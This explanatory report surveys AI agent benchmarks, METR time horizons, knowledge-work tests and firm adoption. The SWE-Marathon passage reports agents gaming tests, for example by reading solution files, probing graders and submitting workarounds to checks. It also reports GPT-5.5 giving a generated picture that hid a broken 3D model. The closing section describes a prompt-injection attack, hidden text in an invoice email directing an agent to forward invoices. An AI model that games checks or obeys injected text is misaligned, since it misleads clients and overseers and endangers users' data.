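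For OSWorld, 10 of the 57 sampled failures (17.5%) were wrong verdicts, even though the sample came from the improved Verified version. If the same share held for Claude Opus 4.8's failures, correcting them would raise its score from 83.5% to about 86%. The share could well be higher for a strong agent, because impossible tasks make up more of the remaining failures as agents improve. Scores near the top of a benchmark may therefore reflect faulty tasks as much as the agents' limits.

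However, Dong and colleagues didn't audit attempts that the benchmarks had marked as successes. A script that checks only part of a task can give credit for work that a person would reject, and the audit didn't measure how often that happened. The sample is also small, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 22% for the overall rate.

The audit also looked for the earliest decisive mistake in each genuine failure. In 39% of these failures, the agent didn't check its work or react to what it saw. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing no results. In another 35%, the agent planned badly or misread the task. Only 14% came from errors in carrying out a sensible plan, such as clicking the wrong place. Judges often disagreed about how to classify a failure, so the percentages are approximate, but they are consistent with XLANG Lab's findings on longer tasks.

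### How METR measures a time horizon

A benchmark score eventually reaches 100% and can't rise any further. METR's time horizon avoids this, at least in principle, by expressing ability as a length of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable timing and relies on estimates.
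2. An agent attempts each task six times. Scoring is automatic, but people review runs in which the agent may have earned credit by exploiting a flaw in the task.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task, measured in human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

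If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the time a task takes a person, the curve for a typical model is approximately

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^0.87).

An agent with a five-hour horizon would therefore succeed about 80% of the time on one-hour tasks, half the time on five-hour tasks, and about 35% of the time on ten-hour tasks. The task length at 50% success is about five times the length at 80%, as in METR's original paper, which first appeared as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A fivefold difference is about 2.3 doublings, so if horizons doubled every seven months, agents would take about 16 months to go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length.

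METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result.

A five-hour horizon measures how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent with that horizon can't replace five hours of an experienced employee's work, because the people METR hires to do the tasks are skilled but new to the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Its tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work.

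### How fast horizons have grown

Horizons have grown very quickly by any of METR's estimates. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50% horizon is about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The growth rate depends on the starting year and on the set of tasks:

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
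|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Forecasts depend heavily on which of these rates holds. An agent with a five-hour horizon would reach 40 hours, a working week, after three doublings, which would take about 19 months at the slowest rate and about nine months at the fastest.

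Growth appears to have sped up, since both sets of tasks give shorter doubling times for later periods. But the estimate since 2024 covers a short period and few models. Revising the tasks also made measured growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 faster, because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and considers the revised set better overall.

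In March 2026, METR also corrected an error in its statistical model. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models. The doubling times in the table predate the correction and should be slightly longer.

### Why the measurements stop at about 16 hours

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because there are too few tasks that the best agents fail. Of the 228 tasks in the revised set, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR has human timings for only five of them.

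METR estimates the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, which requires tasks both shorter and longer than that. If an agent succeeds at nearly every task, METR has to extend the fitted curve beyond the data, and the estimate depends on a few difficult tasks and on the curve's assumed shape. The uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimate of 320 minutes has a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. For stronger agents, estimates of 20 and 60 hours might fit the results almost equally well.

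The data don't show whether horizons have continued to double every three or four months or whether growth has slowed. METR is working on longer tasks, but to time them properly it would have to pay skilled people to spend days on each one. By early September 2026, it had added no later model to the chart.

### How computer use compares with software work

Almost all of METR's tasks involve writing code or working at a command line, so they are a poor measure of how well AI systems operate ordinary programs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) addressed this by estimating horizons from existing benchmarks in other fields. Agents had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, mathematics and science questions. On visual computer use, measured by OSWorld and the web benchmark WebArena, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or roughly two minutes. These horizons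 were growing at a similar rate but were about two years behind.

The estimate for computer use is rough because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, which don't show how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR assumed that success falls as quickly as it does on software tasks.

METR mentions poor tools as a possible reason for the gap. OSWorld had found that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures it examined. But agents also did poorly on WebArena, where they could read a page's structure as text and had less need to judge positions on a screen. Agents have since become much better at clicking. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items on the crowded screens of professional software, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for its predecessor.

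Performance on OSWorld 2.0 roughly fits the trend. If the horizon for computer use was two minutes in March 2025 and doubled every four months, it would have reached about 27 minutes by June 2026. The formula above then predicts about 25% success on a 96-minute task, which is close to the 20.6% that Claude Opus 4.8 achieved on OSWorld 2.0.

The agreement may be partly luck. The same calculation predicts at least 39% success on tasks shorter than 45 minutes, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on only 20–24% of them. Both models are somewhat weaker than Claude Opus 4.8, but their overall success rates were 13% and 18%, so their success rose less on short tasks than the curve implies, which means something besides length was making those tasks hard.

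*OSWorld 2.0* reaches the same conclusion using different evidence. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. These percentages match one and four tasks out of nine, so they may be based on very few tasks, and they rely on an average that includes much weaker models. Still, a person can close a moving pop-up in a second, while an agent that sees only occasional screenshots may fail to close it. A time horizon measured on software tasks can't predict failures of that kind.

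### Why computer use is hard for systems that excel at mathematics

In 2025, AI models reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad while computer-use agents still struggled with online forms. Su calls this a modern version of Moravec's paradox, an observation from early AI research that it is easier to make computers play checkers at an adult level than see and move like a one-year-old. *Computer Use* gives several reasons for the gap besides the varying rules and unwritten procedures mentioned earlier. Mathematics and code are formal systems, and everything relevant is usually on the page. A screen shows only part of the program behind it, and may not show, for example, that changing an order's address will cancel its discount. Programs also change over time, and agents rarely have information about a user's habits and preferences.

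Results from 2026 support much of this account. In OSWorld 2.0, agents did worst when they had to recover information the instruction didn't state, keep track of many items, or choose between conflicting records. The large differences between platforms in OS-Omni also fit Su's argument that every program is a small world of its own.

But GPT-5.5 worked mostly through code and files instead of the screen, and it still missed changes and damaged documents, even though language models are supposed to be strong at that kind of work. This suggests that part of the difficulty is keeping track of a long task as it changes. Better memory and more checking might solve that, though better vision wouldn't, and those improvements would help agents with long tasks in any kind of software.

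Su's expectations about progress have held up less well. He put agents' scores at 30–60% on the main benchmarks of the time and warned of a possible "long slog", with agents falling short of true autonomy for years. Within about a year, one general-purpose model had passed 80% on OSWorld-Verified and another was outperforming people on Linux and Android. Short tasks in familiar environments have proved much easier for agents than he expected.

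His standard for practical use is higher than any of these scores. He argues that many uses of an unsupervised agent need a success rate of about 95% or more from start to finish. Gemini 4 Argon reached that level on OS-Omni's Linux tasks, which take a few minutes, but completed fewer than one in five tasks on an iPhone.

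## Can AI agents complete the knowledge work that people are paid for?

An agent can operate software well and still produce work that no employer could use. Several research groups have therefore built tests from paid work. Professionals supply assignments from their own careers, and the agent must deliver a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a video. An expert in the field or someone acting as the client often grades the result, whereas tests of software skill usually rely on a script that checks files or runs code.

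These tests cover different amounts of work. A *task* is one piece of work with a defined result, such as preparing a price quote. A *project* is a complete commission, often with several products that must be consistent with one another, such as the drawings for a renovated bathroom. A *job* is an employee's continuing responsibility for many tasks and projects, including deciding which are worth doing and being accountable when one goes wrong. By mid-2026, AI systems could match professionals on most tasks in one test but on only about a sixth of the projects in another, and neither test covers a whole job.

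### Results on single tasks

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. These are the mostly digital occupations that earn the most in total within the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote in Excel from a price list, following World Health Organization standards. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

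OpenAI scores an AI system by showing an expert in the same occupation two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a professional and one by the AI system, and asking which is better. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI system wins or ties. When the benchmark launched in 2025, the best score was 47.6%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. Experts preferred its work in 60% of comparisons and called a tie in another 14%.

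The 74% figure doesn't measure how many of its products were ready to use, because an expert may prefer the better of two flawed documents or reject a usable one when the professional's is better.

Some early failures were easy to fix. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, so Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work and look at its finished pages as images. It then inspected its output in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

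Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, has since run newer models on GDPval tasks. GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 5. The firm's ratings come from an AI judge that compares models only with each other, so they don't show how much closer the newer models have come to matching professionals.

Scores can be much lower on shorter tasks. *APEX-Agents* (2026) has 480 investment banking, law and consulting tasks, which take a professional about two hours on average. The agent has to find what it needs in a simulated workplace with about 166 files, many of them irrelevant. In February 2026, the best score was 30%.

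### Results on whole projects

The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, consists of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. They include product animations, architectural drawings, music and interactive charts. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the projects took people a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5, and cost a median of $200. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work.

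When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% (38 of 240 projects), Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. When these results came out in July 2026, Import AI (2026) reported a top score of 16.1%, which is higher by about one project.

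Part of the rise since launch comes from giving agents more time, software and feedback. Agents in the first round had about an hour per project and little of the software they needed. The newest ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised their work and sent it back for revision. Claude Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount, because it costs more to run. But Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had the same software and time limit, so the gap between them is probably due to a difference in ability.

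The 15.8% isn't an estimate of how much remote work AI could do. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require teamwork or contact with the client, which would probably be harder for agents. But they also left out most commercial writing, because AI could already do much of it.

Agents' Last Exam is broader, with 1,490 tasks in 55 professional subfields. Many are projects by the definition above, since experts submitted past work that had taken them days or weeks. One such task is to move a running cheetah from one video into another, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) reported results in June 2026 on about 150 public tasks. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, did best and fully completed 24.0%. No agent completed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks.

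These agents rarely ran out of time. Sun and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the failures of one agent running Claude Opus 4.7 came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The agents often lacked specialist knowledge and wrote makeshift scripts instead of using the software professionals in the field use.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 software tasks that would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours, such as building a working copy of the office chat program Slack. Each of 13 combinations of model and software attempted every task five times, and none succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts. No client commissioned the tasks, so they measure how well agents sustain a long project more than whether they can satisfy a customer.

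The agents had between two and ten hours per task, and nobody told them the limit. Timeouts accounted for 31% of the failures that Desai and colleagues classified, so some agents might have done better with more time. But many used their time badly, including one that made the same tool call 877 times in a row. In nearly all the classified failures, the agent could plausibly have found the fault before submitting its work if it had tested the work better.

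Agents also tried to game the test in 13.8% of the 1,300 runs, for example by reading a solution file or probing the grading program. In 10.2% of runs, the submitted work contained a deliberate way around the checks. Desai and colleagues had designed several layers of defence against these submissions, and none earned credit, but a client who checked less carefully might have paid for some. The rate varied by model, from 26% of runs for GPT-5.5 to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. These are minimum figures, because the audit could detect only cheating that left a trace.

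### One project from brief to rejection

One client in the Remote Labor Index wanted a new bathroom and a choice of furniture layouts for an apartment. The work took the freelancer about 22 hours. The client supplied a scanned floor plan in metric units, photographs of the bathroom and a sheet of extra measurements, and asked for:

- three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic views, a sheet of materials and an editable 3D model
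- six furniture layouts, with dimensions in feet and inches
- lighting, electrical, flooring and toilet-installation plans for the layout the designer recommended
- a clean, accurately scaled digital copy of the original floor plan.

These products depend on one another. If an agent misreads the length of a wall on the scan, the mistake can carry through to all six layouts and the electrical plan. The pictures of the bathroom must also match the 3D model, because the client will choose a design from the pictures and a contractor will work from the drawings.

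GPT-5.5's 3D model of the bathroom was a misshapen block with no surface materials. GPT-5.5 also submitted an attractive picture of the finished bathroom, which it had made with an image generator. A client might have been pleased with the picture until they opened the model.

Claude Fable 5 produced the best floor plan and 3D model of the three AI versions, but the Center for AI Safety concluded that a client still wouldn't accept the work, though it didn't list the remaining faults. When Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring in another project, the Center criticised the crude, rounded prongs that held the stone. Work that looks finished to a casual viewer can still fall short of professional standards.

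Earlier agents made more basic mistakes. In about 400 evaluations from the launch, 46% of products were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupted or unusable files, and 15% were inconsistent across files. Some had more than one of these faults.

### Why the tests disagree

| Test | Human working time | Information supplied | Judge | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours on average | Everything needed | Experts, comparing with a professional's work | 74% (February 2026) |
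| APEX-Agents | About 2 hours on average | Mixed with irrelevant files | AI model with a checklist | 30% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours on average | Everything needed | People, judging as a client would | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Hours to weeks | Instructions and input files | Mostly scripts | 24.0% (June 2026) |
| SWE-Marathon | 40 to 400 hours | Specification, usually with practice checks | Hidden tests, with an AI judge for some tasks | Under 30% (2026) |

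The scores come from different models, so the table can't show exactly how much harder one test is than another. But differences in the tests' design explain much of the spread.

Supplying context makes a task easier. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from GDPval tasks, performance fell. A lack of supplied context may be one reason for the low scores on APEX-Agents, though its creators also revised tasks after seeing how AI models answered them, partly to make them harder. Missing context can't explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, whose tasks include everything agents need.

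Task length predicts how well agents do less reliably than METR's time horizons might suggest. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can sometimes do quickly. Length may predict difficulty within software work but not across all remote work. The kind of product seems to matter more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while most of the Remote Labor Index requires images, video, sound or 3D models, which AI systems handle less well.

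Tests also differ in how they treat a single serious error. Many tasks in Agents' Last Exam give no credit unless the product meets a certain condition. If an agent programs a cutting machine so that the tool collides with something, the agent scores zero, however accurate the rest of the part would have been. On the easiest group of tasks, Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 64.7% but fully completed only 38.1% of the tasks. In GDPval, by contrast, an expert can still prefer a product with a mistake in it.

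The choice of judge can change a score by a factor of two or three. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The AI judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could track progress, but it was far too lenient. To notice GPT-5.5's fake picture, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, and this kind of computer use is still difficult for agents.

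Scripts can also fail correct work. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, checks that matched an agent's answer against an expected one wrongly failed 5 of 23 attempts on one benchmark, while checks of individual database records wrongly failed none of 24 on another. Scripts are therefore better suited to grading an invoice than an advertisement.

Human judges aren't fully consistent either. GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94% of the time, but high agreement was likely because almost every project failed. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. A better reason to trust the launch result is that Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every success and a sample from 50 projects, and found no work that evaluators had wrongly rejected.

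### What a high score would mean for replacing a worker

A high score would show that an agent can usually produce good work once someone else has decided what to make and gathered the materials, which could save a lot of time. If a professional spends an hour checking the agent's work and redoes it from scratch when it isn't good enough, a seven-hour task with a 74% success rate would take them about 2.8 hours on average. A 29-hour project with a 15.8% success rate would take them about 25 hours on average, a saving of only 12%. These are rough estimates because they treat GDPval's win-or-tie rate as a rate of usable work and assume that failed attempts are worthless.

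Brand and Burnham expect agents that score highly to change jobs more than replace them. Workers would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do. Sun and colleagues go further, arguing that an agent able to pass their exam would be ready for sustained work in the profession. But employees also need abilities that these tests barely measure.

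One is the unwritten knowledge that Su described, often called *tacit knowledge*. An account manager may know that a particular hospital always asks for a second discount, or that a colleague's price list is out of date. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, as well as tasks that require proprietary software or communication between people. An agent could get a perfect score on GDPval and still prepare a quote that an experienced colleague would know was wrong.

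Instructions also change during a job. The apartment's owner might see the first bathroom design and decide to keep the old tiles. Instructions in the Remote Labor Index never change, and at launch agents were told not to ask questions. Newer tests come closer to a real job. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives agents a series of connected professional assignments in which they can apply what they learn from one to the next. It also describes ClawMark, a test in which online services change during work that lasts several days.

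An average test score also doesn't show an employer how risky an agent's errors are, because one wrong drawing may cost more than dozens of good ones save. A wrong drawing in a test only scores zero, but if a builder has already installed pipes from it, somebody has to notice the mistake, tell the client and pay to fix it. Until agents can reliably detect their own serious mistakes, a person will have to check their work or the firm will have to accept the risk.

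Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI system that could do all current remote work would probably have general abilities like a person's, and could therefore learn new jobs as they appeared. A very high score would be evidence of such abilities only if the system hadn't simply practised for the test. Developers already train agents on similar assignments. *Sage-A1.5* (2026), for example, describes a model whose training included tasks in the style of Agents' Last Exam. As with other practice environments, the skills learned may not carry over to unfamiliar projects.

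## How quickly do firms adopt AI agents, and what changes when they do?

Firms are buying AI agents quickly, but most still report little change in what they produce or earn. Some forecasters expect agents to spread almost immediately once they can do a remote employee's whole job. Others expect adoption to take decades, however good the agents become, because companies, laws and habits change slowly.

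### Two explanations for the delay

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case for a slow transition in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI, though important, will remain a tool under human control, and that its economic effects will arrive over decades, as those of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet did.

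If a developer trains a model that is better at bookkeeping, someone still has to build a product around it. Accountants have to choose the product and learn where it goes wrong. Accountancy firms then have to change who checks the books and how they charge clients, and regulators may have to decide who can sign the accounts. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lists these steps as invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. A better model speeds up the early steps, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it does little to speed up the later ones, because the obstacles there lie outside the AI system. Factory owners who bought electric motors also had to rearrange production and retrain their workers before they gained much. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

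Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his "sonic boom" argument, instead attributes slow adoption to the limits of today's agents. He argues that firms find them tedious to integrate because they can't yet do all of a human worker's job, and that an agent that could would do most of the integration itself.

Slow adoption today fits both explanations. It would help more to know whether the delay between a new ability and its economic effect gets shorter as agents improve, and whether a better agent could remove the remaining obstacles.

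In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly. They expected the world of 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025". A critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, grants that benchmarks can overstate usefulness and that adoption is slow where safety is at stake, but argues that AI may change human life more than any earlier technology. That could be true even if the change takes fifty years.

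### How many firms use AI, and how much

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. Until late 2025, it asked about AI used to produce goods or services, and around 10% of firms said yes. When it began asking about AI in any business function, the share jumped to almost 18%. Most of that jump came from the new wording, so a graph that joins the two series shows a surge in adoption that didn't happen. On the new question alone, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). That is steady growth, but the survey counts a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as an insurer that has automated its claims.

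*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who reported any effect on their firm's earnings stayed flat at 37%, though firms that were already benefiting may have gained more.

Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years, a useful gain but far from a transformation. Executives may be poor forecasters of a technology that changes this quickly, and many of their answers predate the strongest agents.

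Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. But some barriers to use can be removed quickly. Use of the feature rose dramatically with GPT-5, which automatically determined when to think at length, so people didn't have to change their habits.

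In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reports that about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He puts the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that people produced about a quarter more in the hours they used AI. Even a much larger gain per hour would have had little effect on the economy until people used AI for more of the working day. The figures date from before most firms had agents that could work unattended, and such agents can add hours of work without taking up an employee's time.

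Revenue is better evidence of adoption than survey answers, since customers have to pay. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (*OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put it at nearly $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a source cited by Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026).

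If both reports are right, the two companies together earn about $135 billion a year, or about 0.3% of the roughly $50 trillion the world spends on labour. Customers presumably pay less for AI than the work is worth to them, but even if the work were worth ten times the revenue, it would equal less than 3% of that spending. The growth rate is the better argument for a fast transition. OpenAI's revenue has more than tripled each year, and at that rate a small share would become a large one within a few years. But some of the revenue comes from consumers and some from start-ups spending investors' money, so it overstates how much established firms have changed.

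### What an agent saves on a single task

Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a question-answering service called Search and an agent called Computer. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared the two using a sample of 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same user sent nearly identical opening requests to both. Computer worked on its own for an average of 26 minutes per session, while Search worked for 33 seconds. Yang and colleagues estimated that the whole task took 36 minutes with Computer, compared with 269 minutes for a person using Search, which would cut the time by 87% and the cost by 94%.

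The researchers estimated the 269 minutes rather than timing it. Yang explains, in an article also called *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, that they looked at each action the agent took beyond searching and estimated how long an experienced person would need for it. They also assumed that a person spends ten minutes supervising the agent, which they added to the 26 minutes of machine work to get 36 minutes. The agent would still save time if supervision took three hours.

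These calculations don't establish that the work was correct. The researchers measured quality by whether the user's next message expressed dissatisfaction, which happened after 1.3% of requests to Computer and 2.9% of requests to Search. A user who accepted a well-formatted spreadsheet with a wrong total would count as satisfied. Checking that total properly could take much longer than ten minutes.

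The researchers also have an interest in the result. Three of the four work for Perplexity, which supplied the data and makes both products, as PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* (2026) points out. The study has not been peer reviewed, and its users were mostly enthusiasts and paying subscribers in the agent's first three months. PPC Land contrasts it with a 2025 Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study that compared 48 workers with four kinds of agent on 16 tasks. Those agents were also far faster, but their work was worse, and automation slowed people down by 17.7% once checking time was included.

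Another difficulty is that people use agents for work they would otherwise have left undone. Yang found that 23% of requests to Computer included an activity that the sampled users had never attempted with Search. If a shop owner asks an agent for a market analysis that she would never have written or paid for, she gains the analysis but doesn't save the four hours it would have taken her. The analysis may be worth much less to her than that time.

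Only 7.9% of Computer sessions connected to an outside service, such as a company's database or calendar, and the agent mostly produced research and documents. In most cases, then, someone still had to use the result in another program. A drop-in remote worker would take over this integration work.

### A company that tried to double its output

Software developers were among the first to use agents heavily, and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their productivity within a year. He measured productivity by *pull requests*, proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before merging them into the main code.

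The company reached the target after ten months. It set no limit on spending per developer and encouraged people to experiment, so he and his colleagues treat its results as an upper bound on what firms can expect, not an average.

| Measure | Early value | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
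| Share of pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Spending on Claude Code per developer per month | $42 | $856 |

Not all of the 2.09-fold increase is due to AI. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. In their preferred estimate, AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing with use. Under a less strict calculation, it was about twice its earlier level by the ninth month.

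The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two methods that compare developers only with colleagues who hadn't yet started give gains of about 14% and 18%, and neither is clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect because they treat the steep rise of early 2026 as something that would have happened without the tools. AI may well have caused that rise, since better models came out in the same months and everyone was using them more, but the study can't separate AI's effect from other changes in that period.

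Developers don't seem to have split changes into several pull requests or submitted trivial ones, though a target for pull requests gives them a reason to. The typical pull request got larger, and new features and bug fixes made up a bigger share of the total. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These findings don't show that the extra code was valuable to customers.

The gain was much larger in newer code. Developers who adopted AI submitted 44% more pull requests in repositories (collections of code) created since 2022. In older repositories the increase was 12%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern programming languages, so age may not be the cause. Either way, banks, insurers and governments may see smaller gains, because they rely heavily on software older than this company's.

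The speed of adoption supports the fast view. Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, while one software company changed how it wrote nearly all its code in less than a year. By the end, AI contributed to about 90% of pull requests. The company spent about $19 on Claude Code per pull request, which is little compared with a developer's pay. But software companies have the most technically confident staff of any industry, and even here the gain came gradually, as developers became more experienced with the tools.

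### Where the gain gets lost

At the same company, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many on average. The typical reviewer wrote no more comments than before and approved many more changes without comment.

The company dealt with most of the overload by having AI systems do the reviewing. He and his colleagues found no increase in the share of pull requests that merely reversed an earlier one, a rough measure of how much bad code gets through. This is thin evidence for a fast transition in which firms automate each bottleneck as they come to it. Reversals don't capture service failures, and code that works today may be hard to maintain in three years if no one at the company has read it carefully.

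More code also doesn't guarantee more products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

Simple arithmetic explains how so much could disappear. Suppose coding accounts for 36% of the work of producing a release, and planning, review, testing and everything else account for the remaining 64%. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the whole process takes

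0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

of the original time, so the team can produce about 1.3 times as many releases. I.e. a 180% increase in coding yields a 30% increase in releases. The 36% is chosen to fit the two figures, and 180% is the top of a range, so this is only an illustration. But it has a useful implication. Even if coding took no time at all, the team could produce only 1/0.64, or about 1.6 times, as many releases. Any further gain would have to come from speeding up the other steps.

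*Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* goes further with the O-ring model from economics, in which a team's weakest performer determines what the whole team achieves. In basketball, opponents can keep shooting over the one defender who can't stop them, however good the other four are. As AI improves, people become the weak link, and better AI adds little. This argument is strong as long as firms keep people in the process, but it is much weaker for any process that a firm can hand over completely, as the company above was starting to do with code review.

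Demand is a separate limit, because people have only so much time for new apps. If every developer releases 30% more, many of the new releases will compete for the same users. Some of the missing downloads may come later, since new products need months to find customers, and download figures don't cover software that firms write for themselves. But in some fields, extra output may never help. Narayanan and Kapoor mention law, where competition can turn productivity into an arms race. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, both do more work and the court reaches the same decision.

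Coordinating work is another obstacle to adopting agents outside software. *How Do You Diffuse AI Into the Real World?* (Shenoy, 2026) describes attempts to introduce agents at Long Lake, a company that had bought 35 services businesses, including property managers and architects. A programmer can give ten jobs to ten agents, each with its own copy of the code, and review the results in whatever order they arrive. A property manager who needs a roof repaired can't try the repair on a copy first. She has to find a contractor, get the owner's approval and deal with the tenant, and each step has to wait for the one before it. The documented procedure covers the easy cases, but according to Shenoy, the job consists of handling the exceptions.

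Long Lake profits if its approach succeeds, and Shenoy gave no figures for its results. His account is still informative because he can't blame the customer for a failed deployment, as a software vendor might. His remedies, such as training employees one or two at a time and watching them work, are also slow. It is still unclear whether agents will eventually do this learning themselves, which is the question Su raised about continual learning.

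### Why firms limit what agents can access

A firm that gives an agent a login also has to decide what the agent may do with it. Suppose an agent handles invoices that arrive by email, and a criminal sends one containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the last ten invoices to another address. A person wouldn't see the instruction, but the agent would read it and might follow it. This kind of attack is called *prompt injection*. PPC Land reports that Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, had documented weaknesses of this kind and broad access to users' accounts.

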